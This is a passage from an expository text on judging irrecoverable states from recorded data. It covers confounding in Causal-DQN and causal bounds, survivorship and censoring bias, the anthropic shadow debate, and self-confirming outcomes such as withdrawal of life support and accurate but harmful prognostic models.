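Li, Zhang and Bareinboim turned the lower bound into a learning program, Causal-DQN. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns from screen images how valuable each action is. At each recorded step, an ordinary DQN updates its estimate only for the action taken, while Causal-DQN updates its estimates for all actions. For the action taken, it uses the recorded result. For each of the others, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state, so an action's estimated value falls every time the demonstrator does something else. It finds the worst next state approximately, by sampling states and keeping the lowest estimate.

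In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The demonstrator was an expert program that saw the whole screen, while the learner could not see the opponent's side or the score. The opponent's position was the hidden confounder, because the demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and could not return it. This made centre shots look more effective in the recordings than they are.

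An ordinary DQN trained on these recordings lost almost every point. Causal-DQN learned to follow the ball and place it in the corners, and it matched the demonstrator. The researchers repeated the test with eleven other Atari games, again hiding parts of the screen that the demonstrator used. The table below gives some of the results, and its last row averages all twelve games on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

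| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN learning from its own play | DQN learning from recordings | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Average of all twelve | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat every DQN variant in all twelve games and beat the demonstrator in seven. In Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots from a gopher, the demonstrator tracked the gopher through its tunnels. Causal-DQN, which could not see the tunnels, waited near the centre and moved only when the gopher was digging its way out, which worked better.

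The margin is impressive, but some of it may have other causes. All the programs trained for one million steps, and Li, Zhang and Bareinboim report that the DQN learning from its own play usually starts to improve after about three million. The worst-case assumption also favours whatever the demonstrator did most often, and the table of results does not include a program that simply imitates the demonstrator, so imitation might account for part of the gain. In Pong, at least, the researchers hid things that a player does not need to win, so they knew that a good policy existed for a learner with the restricted view. It is not known whether such a policy exists in a hospital.

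### Why a dead-end needs the other bound

If the lower bound is correct, a policy that maximises it will do at least that well under any hidden confounding compatible with the data, so this is the right bound for acting safely. As with untried actions, a lower bound above the threshold also shows that the state is recoverable. A lower bound of zero does not show that the state is irrecoverable, because a treatment that would save many patients has a lower bound of zero if the doctors gave it only to those it could not help, or to nobody.

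Ruling out recovery takes a low upper bound, and the equation for it replaces the worst next state with the best one:

$$U(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, P(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s') + \bigl(1 - P(a \mid s)\bigr)\,\max_{s'} U(s') \Bigr]$$

The best next state is recovery, with a value of 1, so the second term alone is at least $1 - 1/K$. The bound rises with the number of decisions still to come, so deaths are weaker evidence that an earlier state is irrecoverable. If patients pass through $n$ states with $K$ equally common actions in each, and every patient dies, the bound in the first state is $1 - K^{-n}$. With two actions, it is 50% for one decision, 75% for two and 99.9% for ten.

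Researchers compute upper bounds for another purpose. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* uses them to guide a program that can still explore, by rewarding it for moving towards states where the best possible outcome is good. One example is a walking robot whose demonstrators could sense how large a step it needed to stay stable. The true values of being unstable and stable are 5.0 and 5.5. Ordinary estimates are 10 for both states from a skilled demonstrator's log, and −23 and −42 from a clumsy demonstrator's log, so stability appears to make no difference in the first log and to be harmful in the second. The causal upper bounds of 9.0 and 9.5 are far too high as estimates, but they put the two states in the right order, which is all the program needs.

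The practical versions also take shortcuts that can make the upper bound too low. The algorithm in *Automatic Reward Shaping* skips actions that never occur in a state, although the equation would give them the highest value possible. If every recorded driver braked at point B and crashed, the algorithm would give B the value of a crash, even though no one had tried swerving. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) adapts the method to robots with continuous movements. It replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the recorded ones, assuming the demonstrator was competent, and looks for the best state nearby instead of the best state anywhere. These shortcuts are sensible for guiding exploration, because a program can discover by trial that a guess was too low, but an analyst who uses the same numbers to declare a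 patient beyond recovery gets no such correction.

Even the exact upper bound can be too low when the confounder lasts, as frailty does in medicine. The causal Bellman equation assumes that the hidden factor takes a new, independent value at every step, as the wind does in the grid. Suppose doctors give a preparatory drug only to frail patients, and the drug leads to a state where surgery is the only option. Every recorded patient in that state is frail, has surgery and dies, so the upper bound there is zero. But a robust patient given the same drug would reach the same recorded state, and surgery would then work half of the time.

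Records from places with different treatment habits can validly lower the upper bound. Suppose one hospital operates on 99.6% of the patients in some state, another gives 99.6% of them standard care, and all of these patients die at both hospitals. The success rate is then at most 0.4% for surgery, based on the first hospital's log, and at most 0.4% for standard care, based on the second's. No rule for choosing between the two treatments could save more than 0.8% of patients, provided that both hospitals have the same mix of robust and frail patients and that the treatments work equally well in both.

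*Automatic Reward Shaping* also combines several logs, but it first chooses the best action within each log and then takes the lowest bound for each state. Here that would give a bound of 99.6%, because each hospital's log puts almost no restriction on the treatment that hospital hardly uses. The analyst has to combine the logs separately for each treatment instead. The comparison depends on the two hospitals' patients being alike in ways neither hospital recorded.

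## Survivorship, selection and cut-off records

An analyst could misjudge which states are irrecoverable even if clinicians had chosen every treatment at random, with no hidden information influencing the choice. Some cases never enter the log, and others leave it before anyone records the outcome. A state can look like a dead-end when it is not one if the missing cases are mostly recoveries, while a real dead-end can go unnoticed if they are mostly failures.

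### Aircraft that did not return

During the Second World War, American analysts could count the holes in bombers that came back, but not in those that crashed. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a collection of memoranda from about 1943, worked out what the returning planes imply about the lost ones. In one made-up example, 400 planes attack a target and 380 return, 320 of them without a hit and 60 with between one and five hits. Let $a_j$ be the share of all 400 planes that return with $j$ hits, and $q$ the chance that a plane survives a hit. A plane that takes $j$ hits returns with probability $q^j$, so $a_j/q^j$ is the share that took $j$ hits, lost planes included. These shares must add up to the share of planes that took any hits at all:

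$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{a_j}{q^j} = 1 - a_0$$

The solution is $q = 0.85$, so each hit has a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. This assumes that only hits bring planes down and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane.

Data from returning planes alone cannot show which parts of a plane are vulnerable. Wald points out that if all the holes are in one area, either the enemy never hits the rest of the plane or every hit on the rest is fatal, and the data fit both explanations. He proposes estimating where hits land from the known spread of the guns' fire or from test shots with dummy bullets. In another hypothetical dataset, the engines make up 25% of the area exposed to cannon fire but have only 14% of the cannon hits on returning planes. Wald estimates that a cannon hit on an engine is fatal 53% of the time. If every such hit were fatal, the records of returning planes would include no cannon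 hits on engines.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice in the memoranda to put armour where the returning planes had no holes, although the popular story says Wald told the military to do this. But W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same research group, recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald's analysis began from the opposite reasoning.

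### Populations that collapsed by chance

Ecologists often have the opposite kind of archive, with records of lakes, fisheries and climates that did collapse. They search it for early warning signals. In theory, a system slowly approaching a tipping point takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Its fluctuations should therefore grow (rising *variance*), and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely (rising *autocorrelation*).

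Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested what happens if an archive includes systems that collapsed by chance. They simulated a population of $n$ individuals with births at rate $Kn^2/(n^2+h^2)$ and deaths at rate $en + a$. With their example parameters, the population hovers around 500. Below about 250, deaths outnumber births and it tends to die out. The parameters never changed during a run, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. The paper gives the number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger figure fits better with the reported collapse rate of about 1%.

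For each collapsed population, Boettiger and Hastings took a stretch of 500 measurements ending just before the collapse. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation within a window half that long, moved the window along the record, and measured the trend in each indicator with *Kendall's tau*:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which the later value is higher} - \text{pairs in which it is lower}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

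Tau is 1 if the indicator always rises, −1 if it always falls and around 0 if it has no trend. For both indicators, tau tended to be higher in the 266 collapsed populations, and many values were well above those of otherwise identical populations that had not collapsed. A second model, with two stable population sizes above zero, gave a similar result. Although there was nothing to warn of, an ecologist with only the collapsed records would have concluded that the warning signals worked.

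The false signals arise because a population that drops below its usual size normally grows back, so one that reaches the threshold has usually done so through a quick run of bad luck. During such a run, each count is close to the previous one and far from the average, which raises both indicators at the end of the record.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that these alarms were mistaken even though the populations did collapse. Collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast, because the populations' tendency to return to their usual size was as strong as ever. An archive of collapses contains only the dips that ended in collapse, so it can make an ordinary dip look like a point of no return. Cutting the final dip out of every record would remove the bias, but the analyst would have to know where the equilibrium lies, and the equilibrium moves in a system that really is approaching a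 tipping point.

The "prosecutor's fallacy" in the title means confusing the probability that a stable lake will collapse with the probability that a collapsed lake was stable. Suppose 10,000 stable lakes each have a 1% chance of collapsing by chance, while 20 other lakes are deteriorating and certain to collapse. Of the 120 collapsed lakes in the archive, 100 would have been stable, even though any given stable lake was very unlikely to collapse.

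Boettiger and Hastings also fitted each record with a model of a system drifting towards a tipping point. The drift parameter should be negative if the system is approaching the tipping point and about zero if it is stable. None of the 266 estimates differed from zero, because the model requires a more specific pattern than a rise in variance or autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the bias can still affect this method. The test measured only false alarms, since none of the populations was deteriorating.

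Their preferred remedy is the replicated experiment, which means running many copies of a system and keeping every result, whether or not the copy collapses. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings reviewed the field a year later in *Early warning signals* (2013). Two of the three had written the earlier paper, so the review is not independent of it. The best evidence for the signals in the review comes from controlled experiments with yeast and cyanobacteria, and from a lake that researchers pushed towards a sudden change while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison.

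Outside such cases, warning signals are less reliable. In one model of a hunted prey population, variance falls as the threshold approaches. In a model of a food chain, the top predator dies out without any change in variance beforehand. Other models show all the usual warning signals but have no tipping point. Boettiger and colleagues conclude that the same signal can indicate danger in one system and safety in another, so an ecologist has to know something about the mechanism to interpret the signal.

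### The first flag in the sepsis study

An analyst can also introduce selection after the log is complete. To see what happens around the time a patient's condition worsens, Fatemi and colleagues aligned patients by their first red or yellow flag from Dead-end Discovery. They kept only patients with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and at least 16 hours after it.

| | Whole test group | Kept for the comparison | Share kept |
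|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 2,660 | 77 | 2.9% |
| Non-survivors | 282 | 74 | 26.2% |

Before the flag, survivors and nonsurvivors had similar average death and recovery values and similar scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure, but afterwards the two groups diverged. Fatemi and colleagues write that this "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different", and they suggest that the choice of treatment may have partly determined which patients entered a dead-end.

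This conclusion is much too strong because of the time window, which excludes everyone who never had a flag and everyone whose first flag came within 24 hours. The second group probably includes the patients who arrived in the worst condition. The window also excludes patients who died or left intensive care within 16 hours of the flag, such as someone who deteriorated suddenly and died ten hours after it. Patients like that are among the most likely to have differed from the survivors beforehand. Since no record was longer than 72 hours, the first flag had to fall between hour 24 and hour 56.

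The flag's definition also partly explains why the values before it are similar. A flag appears when both networks' estimates cross a threshold, so before the first flag, no patient in either group had crossed even the looser, yellow thresholds on both. The SOFA scores are better evidence of similarity because they do not define the flag. But patients with equal scores can still differ in frailty or in anything else the score leaves out.

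The divergence after the flag is also expected, because the researchers had sorted the patients by who later died. A group chosen because its members died will look worse as death approaches, whether or not another treatment could have saved them. The researchers describe the flag as a critical point at which non-survivors deteriorate irreversibly, but the divergence doesn't show that the deterioration was irreversible.

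Fatemi and colleagues also report that the values improved slightly just after the flag, perhaps because clinicians had changed the treatment. Chance could produce the same improvement, because estimates fluctuate. When an estimate first falls below a threshold, it is often too low by chance, so the next estimate tends to be higher.

The comparison does support the narrower claim that, among patients who went a day without a flag and then had at least 16 more hours of records, the average SOFA score did not separate those who would live from those who would die. To test the broader claim, an analyst could follow every patient still in intensive care at hour 24, however soon they died or left, and then compare the two groups on measurements that the networks had not used.

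### Patients who leave the log

A record is *censored* if it ends before the outcome. The censoring is *informative* if the record ends for reasons related to the outcome that would have followed.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. A hospital transfers 40 of them to another unit because they seem to be improving, and drops them from its log.

| Group | Patients | Recoveries | In the log |
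|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 60 | 0 | Yes |
| Transferred | 40 | 10 | No |
| All | 100 | 10 | |

The log contains no recoveries among 60 patients, which gives an upper confidence limit of about 5% on the recovery rate. The actual rate was 10%. All ten patients who recovered were among the 40 transferred and so are missing from the log, though each shows that recovery was possible. If transfer had been unrelated to outcome, the chance of all ten being in that group would have been about 1 in 20,000. A log of 6,000 patients under the same transfer rule would still contain no recoveries, and would lower the upper limit to 0.05%.

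Transfers can also bias the log towards recovery. If the hospital had instead sent 40 of the dying patients to a hospice, the log would show ten recoveries among 60 patients, or 17%. Counting an early exit as a success can inflate the recovery rate in a similar way. Fatemi and colleagues count discharge from intensive care as recovery, so a patient who leaves the unit and dies on an ordinary ward a week later can count as recovered. In their data, 9.6% of patients died, compared with about 23% in ICU-Sepsis, which counts deaths within 90 days. The two studies also selected their patients differently, so the definition of recovery may explain only part of the gap.

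If the hospital keeps the 40 unfinished records in the log, the problem can at least be detected. Suppose a program treats the last step of each unfinished record as an ending with no reward. The death value is then −0.6, because 60 of the 100 records end in death, and this implies a 40% chance of survival. The recovery value is 0, because no record ends in recovery, and this implies a 0% chance of survival. With complete records the two estimates would agree. Here they differ by 40 percentage points, which is the share of records that were cut off.

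Statisticians have several ways to correct for censoring, and each needs its own assumption.

| Method | Assumption | Recovery rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the patients who left | Leaving was unrelated to the outcome | 0% |
| Give more weight to similar patients who stayed | The records contain every factor that affected both leaving and the outcome, and every kind of patient had some chance of staying | 0% |
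| Predict the missing outcomes from similar patients who stayed | Patients with the same records had the same prospects whether or not they left | 0% |
| Calculate the best and worst cases | The number who left is known | 0% to 40% |
| Trace a random sample of those who left | Tracing is equally successful for patients who recovered and patients who died | About 10% |

The second method, *inverse probability of censoring weighting*, multiplies each remaining patient by

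$$w = \frac{1}{\Pr(\text{stay} \mid \text{recorded history})}$$

Suppose the ten patients who recovered were among 20 whose blood pressure had visibly improved, and the hospital had transferred 16 of the 20 and kept four, two of whom recovered. Each of the four would count five times, and the method would correctly give ten recoveries. In the original example, the hospital kept nobody who was going to recover, so any weighting of its 60 recorded deaths gives zero recoveries, and a model trained on them will predict 40 more deaths.

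Reporting the best and worst cases is more honest, but the range from 0% to 40% leaves the question open. A single recovery among the 40 would bring the overall rate to 1% and overturn a verdict based on a 1% threshold. Tracing patients would therefore help far more than a better statistical model. If the hospital traced a random 20 of the 40, it would expect to find about five recoveries. Tracing can't help when a record ends because staff withdrew life support, since the outcome under continued treatment never happened.

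### Catastrophes that destroy the record-keeper

Geologists will never find evidence of a past catastrophe that ended all life on Earth, because they would not exist if one had happened. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave this gap in the record its name and argued that it makes the most destructive events look rarer than they are.

Their simplest model has one period in which a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, happens with probability $P$. Humanity survives an eruption with probability $Q$. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

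$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, the share that survivors would see is 1 in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. For example, no very large young craters are known on Earth, but if a giant impact had occurred in the last million years, people could not have lived to map its crater. Physicists had also argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that any observer would find an intact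 planet, however dangerous such collisions were.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 compares a known probability with the frequency that survivors should expect to see. A geologist instead has to infer an unknown probability from an observed frequency. Survival is part of the evidence, because a long history without a fatal eruption would be very surprising if eruptions were common and usually fatal.

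To see how the two effects combine, suppose a civilisation has lived through 11 periods with one eruption and knows that $Q = 0.1$. It wants to compare an eruption probability of 1/2 with one of 1/11.

| Evidence | Hypothesis it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| One eruption in 11 periods, given that none was fatal | 1/2 | 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

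The second row is the anthropic shadow. Thomas argues that those who worry about it neglect the first row, which more than makes up for it. The probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal, is

$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k}\, Q^k$$

The factor $Q^k$ is the same for every value of $P$, so it cancels when those values are compared. The rest of the product is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin, and with a long enough record the best estimate is close to the observed frequency. Ćirković and colleagues use the same product when they extend their model to a series of disasters, so that extension supports Thomas on this point.

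How informative a record of only survivors is depends on how they were selected. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not the diet helped. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, the same record would be strong evidence for the diet.

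The dispute is about which of these cases is more like ours. Nobody chose the Earth from a list of surviving planets, but nobody could have been here to study it if it had not survived. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geological record from a safe distance. The Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption, so the shadow does not affect the Martian's estimate. A geologist on Earth has the same data and differs only in knowing "I am the one on Earth". Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

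This step depends on a contested view about what people can learn from finding out who they are. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, defends a version of the principle that one's confidence in an event should normally match its known chance. On some other views, one should also consider how many observers each hypothesis predicts, and Thomas expects disagreement on this point. At least one rival view leads to the same conclusion in a simple case. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* treats each person as a random draw from all observers and compares two equally plausible levels of nuclear risk, one giving humanity a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War and the other a 90% chance. After survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 1.1%.

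## When the decision-maker's forecast produces the outcome

When clinicians judge a patient to be beyond recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies and is logged as one more death in that state. The hospital never learns what would have happened if treatment had continued, yet the record looks complete, and anyone who later looks up similar patients will find the judgement confirmed. Such a death is a *self-confirming outcome*, meaning one brought about by a decision that was based on predicting it.

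### A forecast that cannot fail

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, use an invented patient, Hans, to show how a forecast can produce the outcome it predicts. Hans is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. If the tests were right, Hans would have had a poor outcome anyway, and the forecast only changed how it came about. Mertens and colleagues call such a forecast *operative*. If the tests were wrong, the forecast was *transformative*, because Hans would have recovered with continued support. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases.

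| Forecast and decision | Patient would recover with support | Patient would not recover with support |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, so staff withdraw support | Dies, and the forecast looks right | Dies, and the forecast looks right |
| Good, so staff continue support | Recovers, and the forecast looks right | Does not recover, and staff see the error |

If doctors withdraw life support from every patient they expect to die, and those patients then die, only forecasts of recovery can turn out to be wrong. If doctors instead tossed a coin for each patient and withdrew support after every tails, tails would predict death perfectly, even though the toss is unrelated to the patient's condition.

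When doctors act on an old test, its mistakes can distort the evaluation of a new one. One established test checks whether stimulating a nerve produces a response in the brain, and Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. Of 100 patients who could recover, about eight would therefore get a result that points to a poor outcome. Suppose doctors act on this test while researchers evaluate a new one, and all eight patients die after staff withdraw support. A new test that makes the same eight mistakes will appear correct for these patients, while a better test that predicts their recovery will appear wrong. Hiding the new test's results from the doctors would stop them from acting on it as well, but it wouldn't solve this problem because they would still act on the old test. In one review, only 9 of 73 studies reported taking this precaution.

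### Thirty-eight experts and 1,431 deaths

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists how many such patients might have recovered. They used a 2010 to 2022 registry from one centre in Pittsburgh of adults who were still unresponsive after doctors restarted their hearts. They left out patients who died because of an existing advance directive, since those deaths did not depend on a forecast.

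Of the remaining 2,391 patients, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or discharge without regaining consciousness. The other 1,431, about 60%, died in circumstances that left their prospects uncertain. For 867 of them, staff had withdrawn support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died because several organs failed or the heart stopped again. Elmer and colleagues classed these patients' prospects as uncertain too, because doctors may have held back treatments such as dialysis.

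Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the uncertain cases by video call, in groups of three or four. They saw a case summary, brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more details from the patient's file. Each then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates, about three per case.

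| Threshold | All experts below it | At least one expert at or above it | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The experts agreed that just over a third of these patients were beyond recovery when the threshold for "irrecoverable" was 1%, and about six in seven when it was 10%.

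Elmer and colleagues emphasize the 63.8% most, but that figure depends on the size of the panel. Suppose every expert gave an estimate of 1% or more in a random 30% of cases, whatever the patient's condition. At least one of three experts would then do so in 66% of cases, close to the reported figure. But all three would do so in only 3% of cases, compared with the reported 15.9%. The unanimous cases are therefore better evidence that some of these patients had a real chance. Still, the median of all the estimates was below 1%.

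It is hard to judge how far to trust the estimates. Experts who reviewed the same case again at least a year later usually gave the same answer. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no estimate was below the 25% to 50% range. This shows that experts can recognise a clear recovery when they have information from the whole hospital stay. But it does not establish whether 3% of patients given a 3% chance would recover, and nobody can check that for patients who died after withdrawal.

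The experts also knew that the patients in the uncertain cases had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Elmer and colleagues point out that the experts had developed their expertise without feedback on such cases. An expert who has seen hundreds of patients die after withdrawal may have learned from the same self-confirming outcomes as the doctors who made the original decisions. On the other hand, some experts may have felt tempted to use all seven levels of the scale, including the hopeful ones.

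### From 26% to 86%

Without the experts, the registry data can only place the share of good outcomes under continued support between 26%, if none of the 1,431 patients could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. These are no-assumption bounds applied to missing outcomes, and Elmer and colleagues consider them too wide to be useful for prognosis. The table adds two intermediate calculations from their figures.

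| Assumption about the 1,431 uncertain cases | Good outcomes among all 2,391 patients |
|---|---|
| None would have recovered | 26% |
| The most optimistic expert was right in every case | At most 37% |
| They had the same prospects as the other 960 patients | 65% |
| All would have recovered | 86% |

The second row uses the highest estimate in each case, rounded up as far as the published thresholds allow. This gives 1% for 518 patients, 5% for 470, 10% for 240 and 100% for 203, or at most 256 additional recoveries. If the experts' estimates are roughly right, most of the patients would have died or stayed unconscious even with continued support. But the estimates are for ordinary continued support, and the best recovery probability could be higher if another treatment would have worked better.

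The third row leaves out the uncertain cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly suggests that programs that learn from medical decisions should give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would stop a program from treating every withdrawal as proof of futility, but it would introduce the selection bias that affects any log when patients don't drop out at random. A shock could treat the first heart rhythm in 38% of the 960 patients with known outcomes, but in only 21% of the uncertain cases. The two groups did not have the same prospects, so 65% is almost certainly too high.

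An earlier estimate is less reassuring than the second row. In a 2016 study cited in *Burying our mistakes* (Graham, 2020), Elmer, Torres and colleagues estimated that 26% of patients whose life support ended within 72 hours would have survived with continued treatment, and that 64% of those survivors would have made a good recovery. This would mean about 2,300 more survivors a year in the United States. Such an estimate has to draw on patients whose treatment continued, so it is too high if doctors withdrew support from patients they could see were worse off.

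The experts in the 2025 study gave lower estimates for patients who died within 72 hours than for those who died later. Many of these early deaths were from organ failure, which killed patients a median of 15 hours after the arrest, so the lower estimates do not refute the earlier figure. But they leave the number of avoidable deaths very uncertain, even among researchers who have studied the question for a decade.

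### A harmful model that stays accurate

The loop can become harder to break once a hospital builds a prediction model from its records and uses the forecasts to decide whom to treat. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and the model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure. These patients stop receiving ECMO, so their survival may get worse. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will not show it.

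Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital can miss such a mistake if it only checks whether the model's forecasts remain accurate. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life because of the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival, which predicts a higher chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, and stops treating patients with fast-growing ones. But radiotherapy works better against fast-growing tumours, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

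Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last row measures how well the model ranks survivors above non-survivors. For a model that sorts patients into only two groups, it is

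$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\Pr(\text{better forecast} \mid \text{survived}) + \Pr(\text{worse forecast} \mid \text{died})\Bigr]$$

Before the change, the model's average accuracy across survivors and deaths is (60/100 + 60/100)/2, or 0.60. Afterwards it is (60/80 + 80/120)/2, or 0.71. Measured accuracy rises even though twenty more patients die, because the patients who lost their treatment were those the model had already predicted would do badly.

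The theorem covers a model with one yes-or-no feature, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Once the model is in use, only patients with the better forecast receive the treatment. If the treatment never lowers survival in either group, the model's area under the curve cannot fall. Patients with good forecasts can only benefit if the hospital used to treat no one, but if it used to treat everyone, withdrawing the treatment harms the other group whenever it had been working. The result does not depend on how accurate the model was on the old records, so thorough testing beforehand does not protect patients from this harm.

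A model's accuracy can also fall because its use helps patients. Suppose another hospital has not been giving patients a certain drug, and 60% of its low-risk patients and 40% of its high-risk patients survive. It then starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, whose survival rises to 55%. If the groups are equal in size, the model's area under the curve drops from 0.60 to 0.53. An administrator who looked only at this figure might abandon a policy that was saving lives.

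*Calibration* is a different measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But people often respond to drift by updating the model on recent data. The updated model would predict 20%, which would be correct for as long as the centre withheld radiotherapy from these patients.

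van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect. In other words, the forecasts made no difference to anyone's outcome. That rules out new harm, but it is no evidence that the existing treatment is right. Suppose doctors were already withdrawing support from everyone in a certain state. A model trained on their records predicts that nobody will survive, the doctors carry on as before, and nobody survives. Calibration is perfect in both periods, even if continued support would have saved 30% of the patients.

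These results concern a deliberately simple case, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave models with several features and mixed earlier policies to future work. Their simulations produced harmful models whose accuracy rose, sometimes by more than 0.1 in the area under the curve, without extreme treatment effects. The simulations do not show how many models in use are harmful.

### Withdrawal in the sepsis study

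When Fatemi and colleagues search for dead-ends in sepsis data, they count disconnecting a patient from life support as a death. If a patient died because treatment stopped, the death is not evidence that every treatment would have failed.

The effect on the estimates comes from the actions available to the networks, which are 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Stopping vasopressors would appear in the log as a dose of zero, but disconnecting a ventilator is not one of the actions. Mechanical ventilation appears only among the measurements that describe the patient, so Dead-end Discovery treats its withdrawal as part of the course of the illness for patients in certain states.

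Let $r$ be the chance of recovery from some state with continued support, and $w$ the chance that staff withdraw support there. If withdrawal always leads to death, and staff do not single out the patients with the worst prospects within the state, the recovery rate in the log is

$$(1 - w)\,r$$

With $r$ at 30% and $w$ at 90%, the recovery rate in the log would be 3%. If the dose affects neither number, all 25 treatments have a death value of −0.97. If staff always withdraw support in that state, the value is −1 and the state meets the mathematical definition of a dead-end.

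To support their findings, Fatemi and colleagues print clinicians' notes on three patients who died. The notes for all three mention moving to "comfort measures only." At the institution described in *Physician perspectives and compliance with patient advance directives*, this means stopping every treatment not intended to relieve discomfort.

For the first patient, the networks' estimates dropped sharply between two four-hour blocks. In the second block, a nurse wrote that staff were waiting for the patient's brother and might then move to comfort care. The second patient's last note recorded some improvement in blood acidity, though the patient was on maximum doses and full ventilation. Eight hours later the family asked for comfort care, and the patient died soon afterwards. The third patient's last note set out a plan to remove the breathing tube and move to comfort care.

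All three patients were desperately ill, and the clinicians may well have been right about each of them. But their notes don't independently confirm the networks' output. If the clinicians lose hope and withdraw support, their decision produces both the note and the death on which the networks train, so the note would match the networks' output just as well if the clinicians had been wrong.

Data from elsewhere suggest that this could affect many deaths. *Limitations of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Croatia* cites a Spanish study in which doctors had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 36% of the patients who died of sepsis with organ failure. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* covers 136,236 admissions in the United States, including 878 patients who moved to comfort measures within 24 hours. A standard severity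 score predicted that 39.6% of these 878 would die in hospital, and 74.1% did. Among patients on full treatment, the score predicted that 10.5% would die, and 6.5% did.

Stopping treatment may not explain the whole gap. Clinicians may have known that the 878 patients were much sicker than their scores implied, in ways the score does not measure. But an analyst whose log records only the deaths would attribute all 651 to the patients' condition.

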